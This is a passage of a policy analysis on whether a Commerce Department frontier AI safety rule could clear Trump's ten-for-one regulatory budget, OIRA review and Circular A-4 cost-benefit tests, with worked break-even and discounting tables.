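The administration's account of the Treasury figure answers part of this criticism. The White House (2025) attributes the Treasury's entire $128.6 billion in savings to one rule from FinCEN, the department's financial crimes office. This is almost certainly the rule that freed most companies from reporting who really owns them. OIRA's exact figure, $128,571 million, is what its formula gives for a saving of $9 billion a year forever ($9 billion / 0.07). So the obsolete tax documents seem to have added more than a hundred actions to the Treasury's count but almost nothing to its savings.

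That rule removed a real requirement, although its value is uncertain. The American Action Forum put the savings at $84 billion, but an agency can claim a large saving only once. When FinCEN made the rule permanent in 2026, it estimated further savings of only about $220,000 a year because the 2025 version, an interim final rule, had already taken effect (American Action Forum, *The Daily Dish*, 2026).

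Homeland Security's $47.7 billion also comes from a mixture of changes. The GW Regulatory Studies Center objects that the department claimed credit for rescinding security standards for chemical plants, although Congress had let the law behind them expire in July 2023. But the White House attributes $25.4 billion to letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at security checks. If OIRA included that amount in the department's total, the chemical standards can account for less than half of the total. The American Action Forum calls the administration's valuation of the shoe policy an "ad hoc estimate".

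These examples suggest that OIRA lets agencies count obsolete documents as repeals and accepts generous estimates of the value of people's time as savings. Since letting passengers keep their shoes on was counted as $25.4 billion in savings, Commerce could reasonably ask for full credit for making a patent application or a business survey quicker to complete.

Supporters of the order see the results as proof that it works. The White House says agencies saved more in under a year than in all four years of Trump's first term. Owens (2026) credits "disciplined regulatory review" in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. An independent count by the American Action Forum gives supporters some support. Counting only published rules with measurable effects, the Forum found 40 deregulatory and 3 regulatory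 rules in calendar year 2025, or about thirteen to one, with net savings of $140 billion.

That success depended on a few very large repeals and on agencies regulating less. The American Action Forum calculated that without the ownership rule and the repeal of minimum staffing levels in nursing homes, the year's final rules would have added $9.4 billion in costs. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the number of final rules with large economic effects fell from 129 in 2024 to 43 in 2025. An agency that issues no new rules needs no offsets, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of how hard it is to offset an expensive rule.

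### A harder year in 2026

Agencies issued more new rules in 2026, and the ratio of deregulatory to regulatory rules fell. The American Action Forum counted 70 deregulatory and 11 regulatory rules between 1 October 2025 and 2 July 2026, a little over six to one. A later tally in its *Week in Regulation* (2026) listed 70 and 13 for the calendar year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted all significant rules published in 2026 up to 30 June and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory, about two to one.

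These counts don't show that agencies have failed, because they leave out most of the guidance and minor changes that the order allows. The 28 regulatory rules would need 280 deregulatory actions, so agencies would have to find 221 more from such guidance and minor changes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute concluded that the administration had "yet to demonstrate the full ten-for-one accounting". The official ratio will remain difficult to check because it includes items that agencies never publish in the Federal Register, as American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* pointed out about the 2025 figures.

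The savings are far larger than in 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency claims to have saved $1.6 trillion, more than the $1.5 trillion OIRA projected for the entire government (*EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation*, WMAL, 2026). *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) attributes about $1.3 trillion to ending greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and about $310 billion to repealing parts of the standards for power plants. The American Action Forum recorded $1.09 trillion for the vehicle rule. Without that rule, the government's net savings for the fiscal year up to 2 July were about $18 billion.

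The estimated savings from the power plant repeal changed even more. The American Action Forum listed $9.6 billion for the proposed repeal, about one thirtieth of what EPA claimed for the final version. The two figures may cover different periods or be based on different assumptions about energy prices. But a thirtyfold difference in the estimated savings from one repeal is much larger than any uncertainty about what companies would spend to comply with an AI safety rule.

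Critics say the EPA savings are illusory, and Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, calls them "a house of cards". McDonald (2026), in FactCheck.org's *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, explains that the $1.3 trillion leaves out every benefit of the vehicle standards. EPA's own high-end estimate of the repeal's costs exceeds $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports an analysis that corrects EPA's assumptions and accounting errors and finds a net loss of $670 billion.

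These are strong objections to the repeal as a policy, but most do not reduce EPA's credit under the order. Lost benefits do not reduce a repeal's savings, and fuel savings count as a benefit, so drivers' extra spending on fuel does not reduce them either. EPA therefore appears to have far more savings than it could use for its own rules. The example AI rule would need about 0.05% of the $1.3 trillion.

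### The missing allowances

As of early December, neither the cost allowances for 2026 and 2027, including Commerce's, nor OIRA's final accounting for fiscal year 2026 appears to have been published. The accounting may come soon, since the administration announced its 2025 results in late December 2025.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects the allowances to be a better test than the 2025 results, because agencies will find it harder to meet a preset target by removing rules that have already lapsed. That depends on OMB setting the targets in advance, because if it publishes an allowance only after the year has ended, it can choose a figure the agency has already met.

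Commerce's allowance for 2027 probably has no room for a frontier AI safety rule, because the administration published the 2026 regulatory plan on 3 July, almost three weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. If the Act passed, Commerce would have to ask the Director for a larger allowance, rely on the exception for rules required by law, or find savings to offset the rule's full cost.

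### What happened under the 2017 order

*The Faux Scholarship Foundation of the Regulatory Rollback Movement* (2020), a critical law review article, called the two-for-one order of 2017 "a radical experiment never before tried in the United States". It cites Trump's campaign claim that excessive regulation cost the economy $2 trillion a year. In *Trump 2.0*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute gives a similar figure for the yearly cost of federal regulation, about $2.15 trillion, but calls it a placeholder and says that nobody can calculate the true cost.

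Trump's first term shows that agencies can record savings under a regulatory budget while the total cost of new rules rises. The White House's comparison with 2025 implies that agencies recorded net savings over the four years. But costs fell in only one calendar year of that term, 2018, by the American Action Forum's count of published rules. Rules exempt from the budget could explain the difference. Exempt rules are now adding costs on a smaller scale, with $7.1 billion added during 2026, according to the American Action Forum's newsletter.

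A high ratio is also hard to sustain. Agencies can retire an obsolete document only once, and new laws keep requiring new rules. A frontier AI rule issued in 2027 or 2028 would come after agencies had used up many of the easiest repeals.

### Which of the three is scarcest?

Commerce could probably find the 30 deregulatory actions. It finished nine in about eight months of 2025, and at that pace the remaining 21 would take around a year and a half. It could move faster by concentrating on forms and guidance, or need fewer actions by combining the three rules. The White House has also sped up repeals by having OIRA review them in 28 days, or 14 for some, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025).

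Commerce has few savings to draw on, but the rest of the government has plenty. The example rule's $665 million is about 0.3 percent of what OIRA says agencies saved in fiscal year 2025 alone. Commerce can't use those savings without the OMB Director's approval. The Director also sets Commerce's allowance, can let Commerce exceed it and can exempt the rule altogether.

White House consent is therefore the hardest of the three to get. The record supports this, because the administration evidently allows expensive rules when it wants them. OIRA does not seem to have penalised the 14 agencies that recorded no savings in 2025. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, agencies published 11 regulatory rules costing $45.7 billion, more than sixty times the cost of the example rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of completed regulatory actions includes new requirements for renewable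 fuel, which EPA had expected at the proposal stage to cost $12.2 billion.

The White House can also withhold consent without openly rejecting an AI safety rule. The Director could decline a transfer as not appropriate. OIRA could count a combined rule as three, or reject Commerce's estimate of the time it had saved patent applicants. Each decision would look like technical accounting, and Clark provides no appeal against any of them.

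Officials may see little reason to consent if they can influence AI companies in other ways. The Competitive Enterprise Institute observes that regulators make AI policy less through formal rules than through government purchasing, technical standards, partnerships and informal pressure. Most of these methods need no offsets. A White House satisfied with voluntary testing might neither oppose a safety rule nor help it. Commerce would then have to find about $57 million a year in savings from its own regulations, which would be a serious problem because it recorded no savings in 2025.

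## Does preventing a catastrophe count in the rule's favour?

Commerce would have to find those savings however much harm its rule prevented, because the regulatory budget counts only costs. Executive Order 12866 still requires the department to weigh benefits against costs, and avoiding a catastrophe counts as a benefit in that analysis, but it would not reduce the offsets the rule needs.

Clark writes that the order "has no effect on the consideration of benefits in informing any regulatory decisions". That is true of the analysis an agency has to write, but less true of what the agency can do afterwards, because a rule that easily passes the benefit test can still have to wait for offsetting cost savings.

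The cost-only design follows from the order's stated policy, published in the Federal Register, of reducing "the private expenditures required to comply with Federal regulations". Private losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack would fall outside that aim because they are not compliance costs.

Preventing harm can help a rule get an exemption, especially the one for national security. Without an exemption, a rule's benefits do not reduce the offsets it needs, even if Congress has decided that the protection is worth the expense. Some statutes forbid agencies to consider cost when they set a standard. Clark says an agency must obey such a statute but will generally have to offset the standard's cost through other actions.

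### A rule that breaks even

The example rule costs companies $50 million a year to run. Suppose it guards against a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, which is also an invented figure. Leaving set-up costs aside, the rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least:

$50 million / $100 billion = 1 in 2,000

The rule would break even if it halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. How hard it is to break even depends on the risk without the rule. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the rule would need to remove only a twentieth of the risk. If it were already below 1 in 2,000, even a rule that removed all the risk would cost more than the harm it prevented.

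The table shows the yearly result for four reductions in probability.

| Cut in yearly probability | Expected harm avoided | Benefits minus costs | Cost to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10m | −$40m | $50m |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50m | $0 | $50m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100m | +$50m | $50m |
| 1 in 100 | $1bn | +$950m | $50m |

The first rule should fail under Executive Order 12866 unless it has other benefits, and the last should pass easily. All four rules have the same entry in the last column, and each would also need ten deregulatory actions.

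A loss of $100 billion is far above the FRONTIER Act's minimum, which is just over $1 billion in property damage. It would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths if an agency valued each death prevented at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies commonly use. For a loss at the Act's minimum, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability by 5 percentage points to break even, so the economic case for it depends mainly on much larger disasters.

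The case also depends on what else the agency counts as a cost. Spreading the $100 million set-up cost over all future years at 7 percent adds $7 million a year, which moves the break-even point to about 1 in 1,750. Adding $500 million a year for delayed releases moves it to about 1 in 180. A high estimate of delay costs would therefore weaken the rule's case under Executive Order 12866 and increase the savings Commerce has to find.

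Circular A-4, OMB's manual for regulatory analysis, may provide a way to count avoided harm in the budget. In the 2003 edition, which the Yale Journal on Regulation published in a marked-up comparison with a 2023 draft, OMB tells agencies to value any direct costs that a rule averts and either add them to the benefits or subtract them from the costs. The rule's net benefits are the same either way, but the choice could decide whether the rule needs offsets. If Commerce subtracted $50 million of expected losses from $50 million of running costs, the break-even rule would have a cost of zero and would not be a regulatory action. OIRA would probably reject the subtraction and treat the avoided losses as a benefit, like medical savings.

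### Repealing a protective rule

The same accounting applies to repeals. Lost benefits do not reduce a repeal's savings, so the harm that a repealed AI rule would have prevented should not reduce them either.

Suppose the example rule were in force and cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 100. An agency that repealed it from 2030 would be credited with savings of $476 million in present value, the rule's entire running cost from then on. By the same formula, the public would face about $9.5 billion in additional expected losses, which the budget would not count. The agency could then use the credit to offset a new rule that cost as much and prevented nothing. EPA appears to have earned credit this way when it repealed vehicle emission standards.

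Executive Order 12866 should block the worst of these trades because it requires agencies to weigh the benefits and costs of repeals too, but this check may be weaker in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that in October 2025 Clark encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses, and it describes impact analysis as "taking a back seat". If an agency repealed an AI safety rule as unlawful, it might never estimate the protection lost.

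### The return to the 2003 Circular A-4

OMB replaced the 2003 edition of the circular in November 2023 and restored it in February 2025, as the deregulation order required. The 2023 edition had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 but to ordinary final rules only since 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). The return to the 2003 edition affects whether Commerce could show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and how strict a rule it could defend to OIRA, but it does not change the offsets a rule needs for a given cost.

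The clearest difference is in discount rates. The 2003 edition of *Circular A-4* uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. According to Pizer and Prest (2025), the 2023 edition lowered the 3 percent rate to 2 percent and dropped the 7 percent rate, which represents the return on private capital. OMB instead recommended a "shadow price of capital", which gives extra weight to effects that displace or add to investment, so that agencies need not discount all effects at a higher rate. In the schedule OMB (2023) published, the 2 percent rate falls in steps from 2080, reaching 1.1 percent by 2164.

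The table compares two invented losses at each rate. The last row shows how much the yearly probability of the permanent loss would have to fall to justify spending $50 million a year on preventing it.

| | 2% (2023 edition) | 3% (2003 edition) | 7% (2003 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of a $100bn loss 50 years away | $37bn | $23bn | $3.4bn |
| Present value of losing $10bn a year for ever | $500bn | $333bn | $143bn |
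| Break-even cut in probability for the permanent loss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,900 |

Public Citizen (2023), an advocacy group, objects that higher discount rates favour weak regulation, because companies pay to comply in the near term while the public often benefits much later. It supported the 1.7 percent rate that OMB proposed in April 2023, but OMB raised the rate to 2 percent in the final version.

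The objection applies to some AI risks much more than others. A cyberattack that did all its damage in one year would have the same break-even point at any discount rate, because the agency would discount that year's compliance costs and expected harm equally. The rate matters for a disaster whose effects last for generations, and for a rule whose costs come decades before its benefits. The 2003 edition allows agencies to add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations, so Commerce could include one.

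The editions also differ on harm abroad. According to Febrizio and colleagues, the 2023 edition told agencies to consider all of a rule's relevant effects, including, in some cases, those on foreigners living abroad. The 2003 edition focuses on people in the United States. A pathogen designed with an American company's model could spread anywhere. If half of the $100 billion loss fell on other countries and Commerce left that half out of its main estimate, the break-even point would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

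### How the manual treats unlikely disasters

Under the 2003 edition, agencies should normally assume that society is risk neutral, and so treat a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $100 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $50 million. Most people are averse to risk, which is why they pay more for fire insurance than insurers expect to pay out. In its 2023 draft, OMB asked agencies to account for risk aversion where feasible, and Pizer and Prest report that the final edition offered ways to do so.

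A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth more to people who have less, and OMB used an elasticity of 1.4 for this, meaning that a 1 percent fall in income raises the value of an extra dollar by about 1.4 percent. If a disaster would take a share L of everyone's income, then for a small change in its probability, people should be willing to pay this multiple of the expected loss:

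((1 − L)^(−0.4) − 1) / (0.4 × L)

The multiple is about 1.002 for a loss of $100 billion spread evenly over a $30 trillion economy, so risk aversion adds almost nothing. It is 1.6 for a disaster that halved everyone's income and 4.2 for one that destroyed 90 percent of it. Assuming risk neutrality would therefore omit about three quarters of the value of preventing the worst of these disasters. Losses rarely fall evenly, and an attack that ruined a small group of people would justify a higher multiple than one based on the average national loss.

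OMB also argued in the draft that a rule is worth more if it helps most when everything else is going badly, because people need help most then. A rule against AI catastrophes fits that description. The 2003 edition lets Commerce depart from risk neutrality if it explains why, so Commerce could still make this argument, but it would have to defend a choice that OMB had briefly encouraged.

The probability is harder to measure because no statistics exist on how often advanced AI models cause catastrophes. In the draft, OMB told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because they were very unsure of its size, but to be careful with highly speculative effects. It acknowledged that people judge small probabilities poorly and that their willingness to pay to avoid unprecedented risks is difficult to measure. Some of the effort to improve the circular began outside government. In *Catastrophic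 risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) had proposed amending it so that agencies would assess catastrophic and existential risks better, using balanced cost-benefit analysis instead of the precautionary principle.

The 2003 edition still leaves Commerce several ways to handle the problem. It recommends break-even analysis where an agency can't put a value on important benefits, and suggests looking for "switch points", the values at which a rule's net benefits change from positive to negative. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, an agency may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each is. Agencies can also survey experts and combine their estimates. Commerce could report that its rule breaks even at a cut of 1 in 2,000 and that most of the experts it consulted expected a larger one.

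Commerce could not rely on a worst-case scenario alone. The 2003 text calls worst-case analyses usually inadequate because they don't show the full range of outcomes or provide a way to calculate an average. It also requires a formal analysis of the probabilities for rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, which the 2023 draft asked for only "when feasible and appropriate". This requirement could apply to a low-cost rule if its benefits were large. If Commerce estimated that its rule cut the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 100, the expected benefit would reach $1 billion a year, and the department would have to support that figure with the kind of probability estimate that is hardest to produce.

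Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. The 2003 edition advises agencies to consider doing more research before regulating if uncertainty could change the result, especially where companies would have to make large or irreversible investments. Agencies must weigh the benefit of waiting against any harm to the public during the delay. In the 2023 draft, OMB put more weight on irreversible harm, warning that postponing protection against it could be especially damaging. Both concerns apply to frontier AI, because a company that builds a secure data centre to satisfy a rule cannot recover all its money if the rule proves unnecessary, and nobody can recall stolen model weights.

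### The case for and against a cost-only cap

Supporters of the order tend to distrust benefit analysis altogether. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Zero to prosperity* argues that regulation will grow back unless Congress makes structural reforms, including a more formal regulatory budget. The institute has little regard for the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 because it did not prevent the growth of regulation. In *OMB's Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite*, a comment to OMB on the 2023 draft, the institute's Crews (2023) called for replacing "net benefit" analysis and for taking "political failure" seriously, meaning the mistakes governments make when they try to correct markets.

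This distrust has some basis when disasters are rare. An agency that wants to regulate can multiply a rule's benefits by ten by changing its estimate of a disaster's probability from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, and years may pass before any evidence contradicts it. Companies' spending on auditors and verifiers is easier to check. But a cap on costs doesn't test the probability estimate, since a rule based on a careful survey of experts needs the same offsets as one based on a guess. OIRA can already challenge a weak estimate under Executive Order 12866, which would stop a poorly supported rule without burdening a well-supported one.

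Another argument for a cap is that it gives agencies a reason to choose their most valuable rules. Suppose Commerce could add only $50 million a year in costs and had to choose between the AI rule, which prevents $1 billion a year in expected harm, and a product labelling rule that costs the same and brings $60 million in benefits. If it ranked the rules by value, it would choose the AI rule, so a cap could favour preventing catastrophes.

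But officials may not choose that way. The labelling rule would produce visible benefits every year, while in most years the AI rule's only visible effect would be its cost. The ten-for-one requirement also interferes with the ranking, because a rule costing $1 million needs as many repeals as one costing $1 billion. Congress would already have made the choice for the three rules that the FRONTIER Act requires.

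A cap should also make agencies repeal old rules, which they otherwise have little reason to revisit. This could be useful in AI, where a test designed for the models of 2027 might be pointless by 2032. Commerce could remove the test, save companies money and use the credit for a better one. But it is hard to tell a pointless safety rule from one that works. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is 99.0 percent with no rule and 99.5 percent with a rule that halves the risk. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the rule was worth keeping, but its yearly cost would be well known, and repealing it would earn full credit.

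The main objection to a cost-only cap is that it can block rules that are worth more than they cost. The damage depends on what the agency gives up to offset a new rule's cost. The table pairs the AI rule with three ways of saving $50 million a year and gives the combined annual gain or loss to the public for each.

| How the agency finds the savings | AI rule cuts probability by 1 in 100 | AI rule cuts probability by 1 in 2,000 |
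|---|---|---|
| Repeals a useless rule costing $50m | +$1bn | +$50m |
| Repeals a rule costing $50m that prevents $200m of harm | +$800m | −$150m |
| Finds none, and doesn't issue the AI rule | $0 | $0 |

If Commerce has useless rules to repeal, the cap does no harm and the public gains from both the repeal and the AI rule. If it has only valuable ones, repealing them is still worthwhile for a highly effective AI rule, but not for one that merely breaks even. The largest loss comes when Commerce can't find the savings and gives up a rule worth $950 million a year. Even if it finds them later, each year of delay would expose the public to $1 billion of expected harm to avoid $50 million in compliance costs.

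Defenders of the cap could answer that government spending works much the same way. Congress does not subtract the value of national defence from the defence budget, yet a limit on spending is still useful. But Congress can consider that value when it sets the defence budget. The OMB Director could do the same for AI by giving Commerce an allowance large enough to cover the cost of the safety rule. Commerce could include its break-even analysis in its draft regulatory plan, but neither the order nor Clark's guidance requires the Director to consider that analysis.

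## What other changes to White House review since 2025 would the rule meet?

A large enough allowance would solve the budget problem, but Commerce would still need to get an AI safety rule into the Unified Agenda and cleared by OIRA before publishing it. In 2025 the Trump administration tightened both steps and gave reviewers new reasons to object to a rule, even if its costs are offset.

### Getting onto the Unified Agenda

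The Agenda began as a way to tell the public what agencies were planning. Section 4 of the deregulation order, as published in the Federal Register, also uses it to control which rules they may issue. Section 4(b) bars agencies from adding a rule to the Agenda or removing one without the OMB Director's approval. Under section 4(c), an agency may not issue a rule missing from the latest edition unless the Director has approved it in writing beforehand. Neither restriction applies where the law requires otherwise.

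The Regulatory Flexibility Act, a law protecting small businesses, requires agencies to publish their regulatory agendas twice a year. According to Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, the administration appears to have chosen to publish a single edition for 2026. That edition came out on 3 July with 3,954 entries, of which 1,119 were new. OMB does allow costly rules onto the agenda, and 45 of the 173 active rules with large economic effects are labelled "regulatory".

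No frontier AI safety rule seems to be among the entries. Dobkin mentions none, and OIRA does not mention AI in its introduction to the Regulatory Plan, which sets out the administration's priorities for the year. Neither document covers every entry, so this is good evidence but not proof. An earlier list, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), shows eight Commerce Department items awaiting clearance on 21 May, and none of their titles suggests a safety rule for AI developers.

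The FRONTIER Act's three required rules could not have been in the July edition of the Agenda, because the bill had not yet been introduced. If the Act passed, Commerce should still be able to issue them under the exception for what the law requires. The optional rules on report formats and redactions, and a stricter second version of the safety framework requirements, would need an Agenda listing or the Director's signature. With one edition a year, a rule that just missed the Agenda could wait almost twelve months for the next one. The section 4 guidance that Clark promised still seems to be missing, so Commerce would have no published criteria to base its case on.

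### OIRA review now reaches the independent agencies

Commerce already had to send its significant rules to OIRA, but independent agencies such as the FTC and the FCC did not. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended this requirement to nearly all of them, but exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025) told the agencies to comply fully by 21 April 2025.

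An FCC standard for AI disclosure and a significant FTC policy statement would therefore both need OIRA's clearance. The rules of a new AI commission would need it too, because the definition Clark cites covers any similar agency that Congress designates as independent. To limit the President's influence over an AI regulator, Congress would at least have to write an exemption from White House review into the statute.

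Executive Order 14215 gives the White House two other ways to stop a rule. The OMB Director can adjust how an independent agency spends its money and, where the law allows, forbid spending on a particular activity. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the President and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch, including officials who write regulations or defend them in court. If Commerce tried to require safety plans under the Defense Production Act and the attorney general concluded that the Act did not allow it, Commerce could not publish that rule, even if it had finished thirty repeals.

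### What OIRA does with a draft

Clark wrote memorandum M-25-24 for agencies new to the process, but the review it describes applies to Commerce too. The agency first asks OIRA whether its rule is significant, and OIRA answers within ten business days if it has enough information. Clark widened the fourth ground for significance, novelty, to include concerns related to the "major questions doctrine". Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. He also included rules that raise significant questions about the powers of the states. A rule under a statute that displaces state AI laws would raise such questions, so it would almost certainly face review.

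OIRA then circulates the draft to other agencies and to the White House policy councils. AI developers and safety groups can ask for meetings, at which officials listen but do not discuss the draft. OIRA publishes the attendees' names and any papers they brought.

OIRA can return a draft rule if the agency's analysis is poor, if the analysis does not justify the standards the agency chose, or if the rule is inconsistent with "the President's policies and priorities". Finding all the offsets would not answer that last objection, and the agency is not allowed to publish the rule until OIRA has concluded its review.

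#### The $100 million threshold

A rule with an effect of $100 million or more in any year is "economically significant" and needs a fuller analysis, including estimates for alternative versions of the rule. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. Trump restored the $100 million threshold on his first day back in office by revoking Biden's order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

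If companies paid the example rule's $100 million set-up cost and first $50 million of running costs in the same year, the $150 million total would exceed the current threshold but not Biden's. On those costs alone, Commerce now has to do the fuller analysis. OIRA would review the rule under either threshold, since its novelty is enough to require review.

### Tests written for old rules

Executive Order 14219 of 19 February 2025 (White House, *Ensuring Lawful Governance*, 2025) told agencies to search their existing rules for seven kinds of defect, mainly to find rules to repeal. Section 4 also tells agency heads and OIRA to consider the same defects when they evaluate a new rule. A rule with one of these defects could still go ahead, because section 4 doesn't ban such rules, but a reviewer who disliked the rule could cite the order against it.

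One factor is whether a rule on a matter of social, political or economic significance has clear statutory authority. The FRONTIER Act's three rules should meet this test easily, because Congress would have ordered each of them by name. A reviewer could still challenge discretionary provisions on this ground, such as a requirement for two outside testing teams. A rule based on an older statute would be much more open to challenge, because no Congress before the 2020s was thinking about frontier models.

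Another factor covers rules that harm the national interest by "significantly and unjustifiably impeding technological innovation", research or economic development. The impediment must be both significant and unjustifiable. A compulsory two-month test before each release might be significant, but Commerce could try to justify it. The harm a rule prevents does count under this factor, so the department could use its break-even analysis. It could also argue that one federal standard would help innovation by replacing several state ones.

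Clark's memorandum on repealing unlawful rules, M-25-28, has a less direct effect. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, tells agencies to check existing rules against ten Supreme Court decisions. The memorandum does not deal with new rules, and it mentions the innovation test only by cross-reference. But OIRA has little reason to clear a rule that its own guidance would mark for repeal, and at least four of the decisions could matter for AI:

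- *Loper Bright* (2024) requires a rule to follow the single best reading of its statute, so Commerce could not rely on a reading that was merely reasonable.
- *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) sets out the major questions doctrine.
- *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits the penalties an agency can impose without a jury. It could become an issue if a Commerce rule let the department impose the FRONTIER Act's fines, which reach $1 million a day, in its own proceedings.
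- *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) appears in Clark's list as a reason to repeal rules whose basic assumptions no longer hold. A test designed for the models of 2027 could be in that position within a few years.

Commerce may find it easier to get an exemption from Executive Order 14219 than from the offset requirement. Section 7 of the order exempts "any action related to" a national security or homeland security function. It does not require that security be the rule's main benefit or that the rule qualify to skip public comment. A requirement to protect model weights from foreign spies would probably be exempt. The rule would still go through ordinary OIRA review, which has no general exemption for national security.

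### Repeals move faster than new rules

The administration also shortened the time limits for reviewing some deregulatory actions. OIRA's memorandum M-25-36, which the National Law Review dates to 21 October 2025, sets a presumptive limit of 28 days for a deregulatory action that rests on a factual record and 14 days for repealing a rule the agency considers unlawful on its face. Other rules keep the limits in Executive Order 12866, which are 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension, or 45 days if OIRA has already reviewed largely the same information.

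The table applies these limits to a rule that Congress wants within 180 days, assuming that OIRA reviews the rule once as a proposal and once in final form, and uses all the time allowed.

| Rule | First review | Second review | Days left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulatory, with a factual record | 28 | 28 | 124 |
| New rule, facts largely unchanged after public comment | 90 | 45 | 45 |
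| New rule, important new facts | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| New rule, both reviews extended | 120 | 120 | 60 days late |

In the second row, Commerce would have 45 days to draft the rule, take comments and answer them. It could save time by drafting before the Act passed and by consulting OIRA early, as Clark advises.

Reviews sometimes exceed these limits. On OIRA's list for 21 May 2026, a proposal to rescind a rule on job training for parents who owe child support had been waiting 153 days, although repeals are supposed to take at most 28. OIRA allows itself longer for complex or far-reaching repeals, but this one does not seem to be either. One of the slowest reviews, of a rule on unaccompanied migrant children, had lasted 244 days. A proposed rule on health care taxes had been waiting 141 days even though OIRA recorded a statutory deadline for it. The list does not give the deadline's date, so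 OIRA may not have missed it. Still, Commerce could not assume that a deadline in the FRONTIER Act would get its rules through review in 90 days.

M-25-36 also presumes that repeals do not need the consultations required by older executive orders, such as those with state governments. That presumption does not cover new rules, so Commerce might have to consult the states whose AI laws the FRONTIER Act displaced. But if OIRA accepted that savings from displacing state laws made the safety framework rule deregulatory, the rule should get both the 28-day review and the lighter consultation.

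The same memorandum could make a finished AI rule easier to repeal. It encourages agencies to repeal a rule without public comment when they are convinced that it is unlawful and their position has a reasonably good chance in court. A later Commerce Secretary could get the repeal of a safety rule through OIRA in two weeks, even if the rule had taken a year or more to write. Courts may not accept a repeal without public comment. A rule that Congress had plainly ordered would also be hard to call unlawful on its face, so the risk of such a repeal is greater for a rule based on an older statute.

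### The President's AI policy

OIRA checks drafts against the President's priorities, so it would compare the rule with Trump's AI policy. The written policy begins with Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025. In it, he made American dominance in AI the goal and told officials to undo actions under Biden's AI order that stood in the way.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It called on OMB to work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and cited the deregulation order as the model. It also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. A reviewer could therefore quote the plan in favor of a rule requiring tests of whether models help with biological weapons, because the purpose is the same, or against it, because the rule would make the tests compulsory.

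In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws. According to the law firm Taft, the order targets state regulation that the administration sees as burdensome and fragmented, and aims for a single national framework. Under the order, that framework should be minimally burdensome. Rules under the FRONTIER Act would meet the aim of a single framework, because the Act displaces state requirements, but a reviewer could say that licensed verifiers add more than a minimal burden. Rules under the SAFE AI Act would be harder to defend on either ground if states could keep adding stricter laws.

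### Have the events of 2026 changed that policy?

Trump's public position has moved. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the June order on testing new models a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft, written partly in response to Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous to release publicly. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the technology industry was "reeling" by the end of June, and some in it wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

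The later steps were voluntary too. At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed an accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. The task force's report is due between the end of January and mid-February 2027, depending on when the 120 days began. The new Congress will be starting work on its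 bills at that time.

The task force could help an AI rule because it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, whose request is enough to exempt a rule from the offsets. If the task force recommended binding safety standards and Wiles agreed, she could request the exemption and tell OIRA that the President wanted the rule.

The deregulation order, Executive Order 14219 and the OIRA memoranda all appear to remain in force, and none of the 2026 measures so far directs reviewers to favour a compulsory safety rule. OIRA published its 2026 priorities a month after the June order and did not include AI. Clark no longer runs the office, but Mark Paoletta, his successor in practice, signed those priorities and promised more deregulation. The task force members named by the Associated Press come from the FTC, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None is from OMB, although the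 list may be incomplete.

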